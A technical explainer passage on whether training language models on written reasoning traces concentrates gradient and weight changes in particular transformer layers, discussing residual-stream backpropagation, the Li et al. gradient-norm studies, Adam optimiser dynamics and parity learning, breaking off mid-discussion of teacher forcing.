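# Does training on written reasoning steps concentrate learning in the layers that reason?

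## What the question means and how it can be tested

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers that share a design but have separate weights. To make a model better at arithmetic, logic or programming, developers often train it on texts that give intermediate steps before the answer. These steps are called a chain of thought (CoT), and a written-out sequence of them is a trace. In CoT supervision, the target text contains a trace and an answer, while in answer-only training it contains only the answer.

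Traces can help a great deal, but they don't always. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained transformers to add numbers of up to eight digits. Some models learned from the sums alone, and others from the digit-by-digit working followed by the sum. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, the models trained on sums alone failed completely, while those trained on the working did better the larger they were. But when the same team had only 374 short Python tasks to train on, a model that predicted a program's output directly got 10% right, while one that first wrote out the program's execution line by line got 5%.

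These results don't show where in the network the learning happens. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "layer specialisation" for the common hypothesis that shallow layers extract features, middle layers carry out logical operations and deep layers put the result together. If this is roughly right, training on text full of reasoning might mostly change the middle layers. But a written reasoning trace also breaks a hard problem into easy steps, which may not need specialised layers. In that case, the changes would be spread across the network.

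### One question, two training texts

The question "What is the capital of the country where Cusco is?" needs two facts, or hops, namely that Cusco is in Peru and that the capital of Peru is Lima. If the question named Lima instead of Cusco, a model could answer correctly by copying a word from it. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) used invented facts to rule out shortcuts and memorised answers. One such fact was that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, and the test question was who created Kevin's favourite language. The models often answered correctly with no written steps, so a transformer can at least sometimes join two facts internally.

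The answer-only training text is the question followed by "Lima". The CoT text is the question followed by "Cusco is in Peru. Lima".

The transformer keeps a vector at the position of each token in such a text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as a numerical code for the token. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. A layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, an output step converts the vector at each position into a probability for every possible next token.

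Training compares those probabilities with the token that really comes next. The loss at a position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token: zero if the model was certain of it, 0.69 if it gave it one chance in two, 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Added up over the target text, this gives

answer-only loss = −log p(answer | question)

CoT loss = −log p(trace | question) − log p(answer | trace, question)

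Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, write the same two objectives as log-likelihoods to maximise. They train two copies of one 12-layer transformer that differ only in the format of the target text. This is about the cleanest design available for testing where learning is concentrated, since any difference between the copies has to come from the target.

Counting each word and punctuation mark as one token, and leaving out the marker that ends a text, the losses fall on these positions:

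| Token at this position | Next token to predict, answer-only | Next token to predict, CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Question tokens before the final "?" | no loss | no loss |
| ? | Lima | Cusco |
| Cusco | | is |
| is | | in |
| in | | Peru |
| Peru | | . |
| . | | Lima |

The answer-only target has a loss at one position, and the CoT target has a loss at six. Training code often averages the loss over the target tokens, which gives "Lima" all of the weight in the answer-only loss but only a sixth of the weight in the CoT loss. Four of the six CoT predictions ("Cusco", "is", "in" and the full stop) have more to do with phrasing than with geography. The two gradients can therefore differ because of the amount and kind of text, even if reasoning has no effect.

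The two texts also make different demands on depth. Without a trace, both hops have to fit into a single pass through the layers. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes how theorists build transformers by hand for such tasks. Each layer writes to a blank part of the residual stream, which all later layers can use. A hand-built solution to the Cusco question might have an early layer add "Peru" and a later one look up "Lima". With a trace, the first pass ends in the written token "Peru", and a new pass through all the layers starts with that token already in the text. The same layers could then do both lookups. It is therefore about equally plausible that traces sharpen the division of labour between layers or that they make it unnecessary.

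### Why the gradient reaches every layer

The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting at the loss and working back from the last layer to the first.

Write x_l for the residual stream that enters layer l and f_l for what the layer computes. Then

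x_(l+1) = x_l + f_l(x_l)

Let J_l be the matrix of derivatives of f_l, which gives the change in each component of the layer's output per unit change in each component of its input. The derivative of x_l with respect to itself is the identity matrix I, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂x_l = ∂L/∂x_(l+1) · (I + J_l)

Repeating this from the top of the stack, where the stream is x_N, down to layer l gives a product:

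∂L/∂x_l = ∂L/∂x_N · (I + J_(N−1)) · … · (I + J_l)

With two layers, the product expands to I + J_2 + J_1 + J_2·J_1. The first term, I, bypasses both layers and carries the gradient from the top of the stack unchanged. This term is present however deep the stack is, so every layer has a direct path from the loss. The gradient for the weights W_l inside a layer is ∂L/∂x_(l+1) · ∂f_l/∂W_l, the gradient at the layer's output times the effect of the weights on that output.

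He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) derived this for image networks in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*. They called it unlikely that the other terms would cancel the direct one for a whole batch of examples. The product can still vanish, although *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) claims that the identity terms prevent this. If a layer's J is close to −I, its factor is close to zero. In one dimension, ten successive layers with J = −0.9 leave a ten-billionth of the gradient. Still, the direct path matters in practice. He and colleagues halved the signal on that path in two versions of a 110-layer image network. One version failed to train properly. The other, in which they also halved the layers' contributions, ended with a test error of 12.35% instead of 6.61%.

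Transformers also use layer normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard spread. In the pre-norm design, layer normalisation acts only on the input to f_l, so the derivation above holds unchanged until the final normalisation before the output step. In the older post-norm design, it acts on the sum x_l + f_l(x_l), so the direct path passes through the normalisation and the identity term is no longer exact.

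All of this is true of both answer-only training and CoT supervision. "Learning concentrates in the reasoning layers" therefore has to be a claim about the proportion of learning that happens in those layers, since the other layers also receive a training signal.

### What the answer's loss can reach

In supervised training, the correct trace is part of the input. Suppose the model assigns 70% probability to "Bolivia" and 20% to "Peru" after "Cusco is in". The next position still receives "Peru", because that is the word in the training text. The answer's loss, −log p(answer | trace, question), is computed with "Peru" as fixed data, so its gradient does not pass through the choice of that token. The trace's own loss corrects the preference for "Bolivia".

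A written token can also carry far less information than an internal vector. Zhu and colleagues put the token at about 15 bits, and a vector of 2,560 16-bit numbers at 40,960 bits. Some experimental systems pass the vector on directly instead of writing a token, so the gradient can flow back through the step itself.

The answer's loss does reach earlier positions by another route. The position that predicts "Lima" draws on earlier ones through attention, and backpropagation follows the same connections in reverse. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the full gradient as a sum over pairs of positions:

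gradient = Σ over i ≤ j of (effect of the weights, as used at position i, on the loss at position j)

The pairs with i < j train the model to compute things at one position that are useful only at later positions. Wu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with and without those pairs on an artificial task, where a prediction could depend on a function of each of the ten preceding inputs. In the version where one prediction in ten needed those values, the normalised loss was 0.016 with ordinary training and 0.97 without the pairs; always answering zero gives 1.26. On ordinary text, small models such as GPT-2 showed much less of this advance computation, though it grew with model size. Because of these pairs, a loss on "Lima" alone in the Cusco question can still train the model to retrieve "Peru" at the word "Cusco".

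Unlike earlier layers' outputs, the last layer's output at a position affects only the prediction at that position. In answer-only training, the last feed-forward part therefore gets its whole gradient from one position, the question mark, while under CoT supervision it gets gradient from all six. A layer-by-layer comparison will show this difference whether or not the model reasons differently.

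### A reward for the answer also trains the steps

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own text and a scoring rule grades it. An outcome reward is a grade that depends only on the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with one reward for correct answers and another for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. Neither reward constrained the content of the reasoning.

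It would be easy to file this under answer-only training, and it would be a mistake. The basic update, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it for language models, is

gradient ≈ (R − b) · Σ over t of ∇ log p(token t | prompt, tokens before t)

R is the reward and b is a baseline, roughly the expected reward. Here the gradient points towards higher reward, so training moves the weights along it. The sum covers every token the model wrote, including the reasoning steps. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of outputs for each question (16 in this case). It subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *OPPO* (2026) points out that every token in an output then gets the same score.

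For example, a group of four outputs might have two right ones, which score +1, and two wrong ones, which score −1. Training would raise the probability of all six tokens in the right output "Cusco is in Peru. Lima" and lower the probability of all six in the wrong output "Cusco is in Chile. Santiago", including the harmless "Cusco is in". The output "Cusco is in Bolivia. Lima" would also score +1 because its final answer is right, so training would make the wrong country, "Bolivia", more likely.

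The steps carry a training signal, but an imprecise one. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that supervising only the final result gave about the same rate of wrong answers as supervising the steps. To get correct steps, they needed feedback on the steps or a learned reward model that imitates it.

### Four claims and the instruments for them

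The idea that CoT supervision directs learning to the layers that reason contains at least four separate claims:

1. CoT supervision concentrates gradients in fewer layers than answer-only training does.
2. It concentrates weight changes in fewer layers.
3. It moves the computation behind the answer to particular layers.
4. Training only those layers is enough to get the benefit.

Any of these could hold while the others fail, and each needs its own measurement.

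The gradient norm measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in a weight matrix at a given point in training. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in the matrix's gradient. Differences in the norm between layers don't by themselves show where reasoning happens. *NormFormer* (Shleifer, Weston and Ott, 2021) measured gradients in 12-layer models early in training on ordinary text, using a slightly different norm, the sum of absolute values. The pre-norm models had much larger gradients in the early layers, and the post-norm models had them in the later layers. Neither pattern has anything to do with reasoning. A fair test keeps the network and the questions the same, changes only the target text, and compares the resulting norms. Even then, each gradient describes a single step, and over thousands of steps a layer's gradients may add up or cancel.

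Weight change is the size of the difference between a matrix before and after training, usually divided by the size of the original matrix. It doesn't necessarily follow the gradient norms, because Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's own gradients. A layer with gradients ten times larger than its neighbours' may therefore change by about the same amount. Weight change also doesn't measure importance. A matrix can change a lot in directions that rarely occur in its inputs, which has little effect, while a small change in the right place can alter the output of every later layer.

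LoRA (low-rank adaptation) complicates the measurement further. This fine-tuning method leaves the original matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W + B·A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices are 8 wide, training adjusts about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The developer chooses which matrices get such an addition, so the map of changes partly reflects that choice.

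To find out where the computation happens, researchers use three tools, all of which examine the residual stream.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on the vectors at one layer. For many questions like the one about Cusco, it is trained to name the country from those vectors. If a probe succeeds on new questions at layer 6 but fails at layer 3, the country has become readable between those layers. Wu and colleagues warn that probes can overestimate what a model has learned, because the classifier may learn to do the task itself. Information can also be readable without affecting the model's answer.

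The logit lens needs no extra training. It applies the model's final output step to the vector at a middle layer, as if that layer were the last one. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) explains why the additive structure of the stream makes this possible. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) used the lens on two-hop questions. By layer 5 of its model, the in-between entity (the "Peru" of the question) had a high probability at the first relation word. Above layer 5, the probability of the final answer began to rise at the second relation word. The model seems to do the first hop in lower layers and the second in higher ones, though the lens misses anything a layer holds in a form the output step can't translate.

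Causal tracing changes a model's internal vectors to test whether its answer depends on them. Researchers run the model on the Cusco question and again on the same question about Kyoto, where the answer is Tokyo. They then take the vector at one layer and position from the Cusco run and put it into the Kyoto run. If the answer changes to Lima, that vector carries something the answer depends on. If the answer doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the same information may also be stored elsewhere in the model. Probes and causal tracing don't always identify the same layers. In Pengmei and colleagues' models that had learned without traces, probes read the final answer best near the output, while causal tracing located the states it depended on in layers 1 to 7.

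The direct way to test whether some layers are enough to learn a task is to freeze all the others and train. Success shows that those layers can learn the task, but not that ordinary training would have used them, because every layer adds to the same residual stream and a different set might have done as well. The test therefore needs a control that trains the same number of layers from elsewhere in the stack.

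### Putting a number on concentration

Claims about gradients and weight changes need a definition of "concentrated" that ignores overall size. Let g_l be the gradient norm, or the relative weight change, of layer l. The layer's share of the total is

p_l = g_l / (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_N)

and the effective number of layers is

N_eff = 1 / (p_1² + p_2² + … + p_N²)

With four equal layers, N_eff is 4. If a single layer has everything it is 1.

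Suppose answer-only training gives gradient norms of 40, 30, 20 and 10 in a four-layer model, and CoT supervision gives 4, 3, 2 and 1. In both cases the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and their squares add up to 0.30, so the effective number of layers is 3.33 out of 4. CoT supervision would have made the gradients smaller without concentrating them. Real experiments could produce this misleading pattern, because a model that already predicts the steps in a trace well has a low loss on them, and so tends to have small gradients in every layer.

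The effective number ignores the order of the layers. Values of 10, 20, 30 and 40 also give 3.33, although the weight has moved to the other end of the stack, so anyone claiming that learning moved to particular layers has to report the shares themselves. The effective number also changes with how the shares are computed. Squaring the norms first, as some analyses might, gives 2.54 instead of 3.33 for the same four layers, so two studies can be compared only if they compute the shares in the same way.

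## Gradients in each layer with and without written reasoning

Li, Li and Zhou (2024) tested fairly directly whether chain-of-thought supervision concentrates gradients in fewer layers. In *What Happened in LLM Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking*, they paired the same questions with different target texts and computed the gradients in every layer of existing language models. They concluded that detailed reasoning traces make the gradients similar across layers, the opposite of concentration. This is an early result from models of at most nine billion parameters, and the numbers in their tables only partly support it. Much of the effect is a fall in the size of all the gradients, and much of the rest seems to come from comparing answers a few tokens long with whole paragraphs.

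### Three targets for the same question

Li and colleagues used five base models, trained only to predict text, and the instruction-tuned version of each. They sampled 500 examples per task. The tasks included AQuA (multiple-choice algebra problems), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), and several sets of commonsense questions.

In one AQuA problem, a 600-metre train passes a signal post in 40 seconds, and the question is how long it needs to cross a 3-kilometre bridge. The answer-only target is "(A)". The short trace has two lines of arithmetic before the answer. In the detailed trace, the language model GPT-4o works out the speed, adds the train's length to the bridge's, divides, and converts the seconds into minutes, explaining each step. AQuA targets average 3 tokens for the answer alone, 60 for the short trace and 547 for the detailed trace.

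The measurements cover four weight matrices in the attention part of each layer. The query and key matrices (Q and K) determine how strongly one position draws on another. The value matrix (V) determines what information passes between them, and the output matrix (O) writes the result into the residual stream.

For each matrix, Li and colleagues summarised the gradient by its nuclear norm. Any matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts along a set of perpendicular directions, and these amounts are its singular values, σ_1, σ_2 and so on. The nuclear norm is their sum:

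nuclear norm = σ_1 + σ_2 + … + σ_k

The nuclear norm of a gradient is the sum of its singular values, and the ordinary norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. A gradient with singular values 3 and 4 has a nuclear norm of 7 and an ordinary norm of 5, while a gradient with a single singular value of 5 has 5 for both. So among gradients with the same ordinary norm, the nuclear norm is larger for those spread over more directions.

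To describe how the norm varies through the stack, they took the mean absolute difference (MAD) between neighbouring layers. If s_l is the nuclear norm in layer l of an N-layer model,

MAD = (|s_2 − s_1| + |s_3 − s_2| + … + |s_N − s_(N−1)|) / (N − 1)

A flat profile has a MAD of zero. The team also calculated MAD separately for the early, middle and last layers.

### Much less variation with detailed traces

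On AQuA, the base model Qwen2-1.5B gave these values for V and K:

| Matrix | Target text | Early layers | Middle layers | Last layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | Answer only | 37.29 | 16.12 | 3.94 | 17.32 |
| V | Short trace | 5.08 | 2.14 | 0.86 | 2.36 |
| V | Detailed trace | 1.15 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| K | Answer only | 7.20 | 6.29 | 8.40 | 7.06 |
| K | Short trace | 1.01 | 0.56 | 1.11 | 0.81 |
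| K | Detailed trace | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

The MAD for V over all layers is 27 times smaller with detailed traces than with answers alone. It also falls from 4.42 to 0.28 for Q and from 12.91 to 0.64 for O.

Li and colleagues describe answer-only training as producing larger gradients in the earlier layers. V and O fit this description, since nearly all of their variation lies outside the last layers. K does not, because its variation is slightly greater in the last layers than in the early ones. With detailed traces, K's variation is nearly twice as great in the last layers as in the early ones.

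MAD falls in many models, but the pattern over layers varies. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, MAD for V on AQuA falls from 30.72 to 0.65. In the base model Gemma 2 2B, it falls only from 8.31 to 1.45, and with answers alone, the variation is about the same in the middle layers as in the early ones. Short traces don't always lower MAD. On Sensemaking, a task where the model picks the sentence that violates common sense, the same Llama model has a MAD for V of 5.14 with answers alone, 5.28 with short traces, and 0.87 with detailed traces.

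### Smaller gradients or more even ones

MAD depends on the size of the gradients as well as how they vary across layers. In the earlier four-layer example, where the norms shrink from 40, 30, 20 and 10 to 4, 3, 2 and 1, MAD falls from 10 to 1 even though each layer's share of the total stays the same.

Two profiles can also have the same MAD but different shares. Adding 100 to each of the larger norms gives 140, 130, 120 and 110. The MAD is still 10, but the effective number of layers rises from 3.33 to 3.97. The MAD also depends on the order of the layers. Norms of 1, 5, 1 and 5 have a MAD of 4, while norms of 1, 1, 5 and 5 have a MAD of 1.33, although both profiles have the same effective number of layers.

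MAD can't be converted into each layer's share of the gradient without the layer's gradient norm, which Li and colleagues plot but don't tabulate. The tables do allow a weaker check. If traces only made all the gradients smaller by the same factor, MAD would fall by that factor in the early, middle and last layers.

Moving from answer-only to detailed targets in Qwen2-1.5B on AQuA reduces MAD for V 32-fold in the early layers, 26-fold in the middle and 12-fold in the last. A uniform reduction would make these falls equal, so the shape of the profile changed. On GSM8K, the falls are 21-fold, 21-fold and 19-fold for V and 20-fold to 22-fold for K, which is very close to a uniform reduction. The layers' shares could still have changed, since adding a constant to every layer leaves MAD unchanged, but the GSM8K figures for V and K are no evidence that traces even out the gradients.

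On AQuA, detailed traces plausibly even out the gradients across layers for V and O, where the variation is less lopsided. For K, the variation moves towards the last layers. These figures provide no evidence that CoT supervision concentrates learning in a small group of middle layers.

### Why longer texts have smaller gradients

There are two simple reasons why a detailed trace should produce small gradients everywhere. One is that most of its tokens are easy to predict. At the model's output step, the gradient for the score of each possible token is

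p_i − y_i

where p_i is the probability that the model gives to token i, and y_i is 1 for the right token and 0 for all others. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.2, the entry for that token is −0.8. At a probability of 0.99 it is −0.01. Backpropagation starts from this vector and works down the stack by multiplication, so a vector 80 times smaller, but otherwise the same, produces a gradient 80 times smaller in every layer.

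The other reason is that Li and colleagues average the loss over the target's tokens. Each token has a weight of one third in an average answer-only AQuA target and 1/547 in an average detailed target. If the answer tokens stayed equally hard and the model predicted the rest of the trace perfectly, the gradient would be about 182 times smaller in every layer, and each layer's share of the total gradient would stay the same. A trace full of predictable phrases such as "we need to follow these steps" partly resembles this case.

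Li and colleagues tested whether length explained their result by asking the models about popular subjects, such as Charles, Prince of Wales, and using roughly the first 100, 500 or 1,000 tokens of the subject's Wikipedia article as the target. They judged that length had no effect on the gradients and concluded that the detailed reasoning itself made the profiles flatter.

Their table for Qwen2-1.5B doesn't quite agree. These are the values for V, with the ratio of the early layers' MAD to the last layers' in the final column:

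| Target text | Average tokens | MAD, all layers | Early ÷ last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, answer only | 3 | 17.32 | 9.5 |
| AQuA, short trace | 60 | 2.36 | 5.9 |
| AQuA, detailed trace | 547 | 0.64 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K, answer only | 3 | 13.66 | 4.5 |
| GSM8K, short trace | 101 | 0.99 | 4.2 |
| GSM8K, detailed trace | 427 | 0.67 | 4.1 |
| Popular Wikipedia, short | 119 | 1.63 | 3.7 |
| Popular Wikipedia, medium | 499 | 1.08 | 3.1 |
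| Popular Wikipedia, long | 976 | 0.84 | 3.2 |
| Rarely viewed Wikipedia | 98 | 2.41 | 5.5 |

MAD falls by about half as the popular articles get longer. From the short to the medium articles, which are 4.2 times as long, it falls by a factor of 1.5. On GSM8K, the detailed traces are also 4.2 times as long as the short ones and MAD also falls by a factor of 1.5, so length could account for the whole difference between short and detailed traces on that task. It probably can't on AQuA, where the detailed traces are nine times as long as the short ones and MAD falls by a factor of 3.7. Making the articles eight times as long reduces MAD only by a factor of 1.9.

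The largest falls in the table are between three-token answers and short traces. The Wikipedia test doesn't cover that range, because its shortest popular texts average 119 tokens. Extending the Wikipedia trend down to three tokens would predict a roughly fivefold fall between AQuA's answer-only and detailed targets, but Li and colleagues found a 27-fold fall. This extrapolation is very rough, but it suggests length isn't the only cause.

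Predictability probably explains much of the remainder. The rarely viewed articles are slightly shorter than the short popular ones, but their MAD is about one and a half times as large and their profile is more lopsided. The wording of a trace also matters. For short GSM8K traces, MAD for V is 0.99 in the base Qwen2-1.5B and 2.19 in the instruction-tuned version. With GPT-4o's detailed traces, the values are nearly equal, at 0.67 and 0.64. Both models get the same questions and traces, so the doubling has to come from what the instruction-tuned model had learned to predict. Li and colleagues suggest that the style of the short traces is unfamiliar to instruction-tuned models. They similarly attribute the stability of detailed traces to small gaps between successive sentences, which make each token easier to predict.

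The Wikipedia articles contain no reasoning towards an answer, yet their profiles are about as flat as those of the traces. The long article has a MAD of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for detailed traces on AQuA and 0.82 for those on the commonsense task ECQA. The early-to-last ratios are also similar. A better control would keep each question and its answer but replace the trace with equally long, equally predictable text that does not help solve the problem. If the profile stayed the same, the reasoning in the trace would not be the cause of its flatness.

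### Sentences from other problems

Li and colleagues also tested whether the gradients respond to what the traces say. For answer-only targets, they shuffled the answers so that every question had a wrong one. For traces, they split the text into sentences and shuffled these across the whole dataset. Each sentence stayed intact, but it now appeared among sentences from other problems. They compared the nuclear norms layer by layer, using the relative difference:

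relative difference = (norm with shuffled text − norm with correct text) / norm with correct text

With detailed AQuA traces, the relative difference is about 0.8, so shuffling makes the gradients almost twice as large. On ECQA, the difference is between 0.41 and 0.50. The increase is greatest near the bottom of the stack, mostly in layers 0 to 4. With answer-only AQuA targets, the difference is less than 0.01 for all four matrices. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the models can't connect a question to its answer without written steps, but can to some extent recognise irrelevant reasoning when given a detailed trace.

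The relative difference is more informative than MAD here because it compares each layer with itself. A greater relative increase in the early layers means that those layers have a larger share of the gradient when the text is incoherent. This doesn't show that they check the logic, because a sentence from another problem also brings in the wrong names, numbers and subject, and a model could assign it a low probability without following any argument. In the train example, a sentence about cookies would be hard to predict even for a model that couldn't divide.

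Some of the traces that the team counted as correct when calculating the gradients reach wrong answers. One problem asks how many three-digit numbers divisible by 6 have only digits greater than 4. The dataset's answer is 16, but GPT-4o's detailed trace arrives at 18. In an ECQA example, the dataset's answer is "intelligence", but the detailed trace concludes "recall". The experiment therefore compares coherent text with incoherent text more than it compares valid reasoning with invalid reasoning. The answer also sometimes changes between the answer-only and detailed conditions.

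The finding that answer-only gradients don't respond to wrong answers also needs some caution. "(A)" is probably three tokens, and shuffling the answers changes only the letter. A small model that is close to guessing will give a wrong letter about the same probability as the right one. On ECQA, where the answers are words, shuffling does change the gradients of Qwen2-1.5B, and MAD for V falls from 27.40 to 20.02. For Gemma 2 2B on the yes-or-no task StrategyQA, it rises from 36.18 to 289,494.88. Exploding gradients in one or a few examples are the most likely cause of that increase, but it is still hard to reconcile with the finding as a general rule.

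### Reasoning data compared with other long texts

*How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, compared reasoning traces with ordinary instruction data, which teaches a model to respond to requests of all kinds. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. Some were solutions to difficult mathematics problems from the s1.1 dataset, and others to easier problems from GSM8K. The study had no answer-only condition, so it can't show whether traces concentrate gradients more than bare answers do, but it helps separate the effect of reasoning from that of a long target text.

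The follow-up added a measure called effective rank. Divide each singular value by their sum to get q_1, q_2 and so on. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ over j of q_j · ln q_j)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, and a single non-zero one gives 1. Effective rank resembles the effective number of layers, but it counts directions within one matrix, so a gradient could have a high effective rank and still be confined to a single layer.

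In Qwen2.5-7B, the gradient for O has an effective rank of 195 on the harder examples from Magpie, an instruction dataset. It is 263 on the GSM8K traces and 510 on the s1.1 traces. The nuclear norm falls across the same three datasets, from 3.3 to 2.8 to 2.5. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reasoning data has richer gradient structure and is of better quality.

Differences in text length could also produce some of this pattern. For one text, the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one terms, one per token position, so a longer text can have a gradient of higher rank. The team selected examples by dataset and quality score, so length could vary with content.

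The follow-up's plots of gradient size across layers have almost the same shape for reasoning data as for instruction data within one model. The curves are also broadly similar across sizes of Qwen2.5. On GSM8K, for example, both the 1.5-billion and the 14-billion-parameter versions have a peak in the middle layers. The curves differ a lot between model families, and Llama 3.2 3B has larger gradients in its early layers than Qwen2.5-3B. The distribution over layers therefore seems to depend more on the model than on whether the text contains reasoning.

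This fits the Wikipedia figures from the earlier study. Profiles differ most between a few answer tokens and running text, and only slightly between different kinds of running text. There is little sign of a gradient pattern specific to reasoning. However, the curves were compared only by eye, so moderate changes in the shares could have gone unnoticed.

The follow-up also used cosine similarity to test whether gradients in different parts of the model point the same way. Cosine similarity is 1 for two matrices that point in the same direction and 0 for two that are perpendicular. For both reasoning and instruction data, the similarities between neighbouring layers and between different matrices in the same layer were almost zero, at most about 0.002 in magnitude.

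Two layers could learn similar operations and still have perpendicular gradients, because an entry in one layer's matrix doesn't have to correspond to the entry in the same place one layer up. Two unrelated matrices with ten million entries each also typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.0003 in size, because they have so many entries. A similarity near zero therefore doesn't show that each layer learns something different.

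### From gradients to weight updates

In the 2024 study, Li and colleagues measured gradients at the models' starting weights and didn't go on to train the models. A base model may give a low probability to a reply that begins with a bracket, so part of the large answer-only gradient on AQuA may come from the answer format. A few updates could remove that part. The gradients that matter for learning algebra may have quite a different profile, which can't be determined from measurements at the starting weights. Both studies also leave out the gradients of the MLPs, which hold most of the weights in each layer.

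Even a complete record of gradient norms during training wouldn't show how far each layer moves. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, but Adam rescales the steps. For each weight it keeps a running average m of the gradient g, and a running average v of the squared gradient:

m ← β_1 · m + (1 − β_1) · g

v ← β_2 · v + (1 − β_2) · g²

step = −η · m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, β_1 and β_2 set how quickly past gradients fade from the averages, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every gradient for a weight is ten times as large, m and √v both become ten times as large, so the step stays the same as long as ε is negligible. On the first step, after Adam's standard correction for starting both averages at zero, m equals g and √v equals the absolute value of g. Every weight whose gradient has an absolute value well above ε therefore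 moves by about η, whichever layer it is in.

After that, the consistency of the gradient matters more than its size. Suppose a weight in an early layer has gradients that alternate between +10 and −10, while a weight in a late layer always has a gradient of 0.1. With the common setting β_1 = 0.9, the early weight's running average settles at a magnitude of about 0.53, and its √v is about 10, so it moves back and forth by about 0.053η per step and ends up almost where it started. The late weight has m = 0.1 and √v = 0.1, so it moves by a full η in the same direction at every step. After 1,000 steps it has moved about 1,000η, although its gradient was a hundred times smaller. If the early layers' large answer-only gradients vary in sign from one example to the next, those layers could change less than layers with much smaller gradients. Finding out whether they do requires comparing the weights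 before and after training.

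## Parity: a problem where written steps create the training signal

When a model trains only on answers to the parity problem, a layer's gradient can be large and still contain almost no information about what the model has to learn. Intermediate steps in the target text supply that information. Several teams have proved this, which makes parity the clearest case of written steps changing what gradient descent can learn. Most of the proofs concern single-layer models, so they explain why a signal exists much better than where it ends up in a deep model.

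The input is a row of n bits. The answer depends only on the bits at k positions, which are the same for every input, and the model has to find out which positions they are. The answer is 1 if the bits at those positions add up to an odd number, and 0 otherwise. Suppose n is 5 and the positions are the first, second and fourth. For the input 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, the bits at those positions add up to 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the answer is 0.

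Parity is hard to learn because finding only some of the hidden bits doesn't improve accuracy. A model that has found seven of eight is still right only half the time, since the eighth bit is equally likely to flip the answer or leave it unchanged.

### Why the answer alone gives so little signal

If we write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, the parity of a set of bits S becomes a product:

h_S(x) = product of x_i over all i in S

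If we multiply the parities of two different candidate sets, S and T, any bit in both sets cancels because its square is 1. This leaves the product of the bits that are in only one of the sets, which averages zero over random inputs. The parities of any two different candidate sets are therefore uncorrelated.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, used this fact to limit how much a gradient can reveal. Let f be the model's output and h the true parity. With a loss of ½(f − h)², averaged over all inputs, the gradient is

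∇L = E[f · ∇f] − E[h · ∇f]

The first term is the same whichever bits are hidden, so all the information is in the second. For a single weight, the second term is the correlation between the true parity and the derivative of f. The candidate parities act like perpendicular axes, and the squared components of a vector along perpendicular axes can't add up to more than its squared length. Averaged over the candidates, this gives

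average squared signal ≤ G² / |H|

where G² is the mean squared size of ∇f and |H| is the number of candidates. The table shows what this means for the whole answer and for the parity of just two bits. The last column is the square root of 1/|H|.

| What the model has to find | Candidate sets | Upper limit on the typical signal, relative to G |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hidden bits among 20 | 125,970 | 1/355 |
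| 2 hidden bits among 20 | 190 | 1/14 |
| 32 hidden bits among 64 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 1/1,400,000,000 |
| 2 hidden bits among 64 | 2,016 | 1/45 |

An average over a batch also has sampling noise, which shrinks with the square root of the batch size. The noise falls to the level of the signal when the batch has roughly as many examples as there are candidates, which is about 126,000 for all eight bits but only 190 for a pair. With 32 hidden bits among 64, the signal is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds numbers at about one part in 17 million.

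The argument holds for any architecture and depth, and for each layer's weights separately. So in an untrained model, the answer-only gradient doesn't reliably point to the hidden bits at any layer. When Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a small network on random parities, it did no better than guessing once the input reached about 30 bits.

This still doesn't prove that training must fail. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from gradients on a list of random inputs. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, can also find the parity easily, using only about as many examples as there are bits. The difficulty comes from averaging gradients over many examples.

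### Seven small problems instead of one large one

The parity of eight hidden bits can be computed in seven steps, each combining two values. The first four steps each give the parity of two hidden bits, the next two combine those results, and the seventh gives the answer. The first step has 190 possible pairs. By the seventh, the text also contains six earlier results, so there are 26 positions and at most 325 pairs.

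This only helps if the earlier results are right. In supervised training they always are, because the input includes the correct trace. This method, called teacher forcing, turns the seven steps into separate two-bit problems that the model can learn at the same time.

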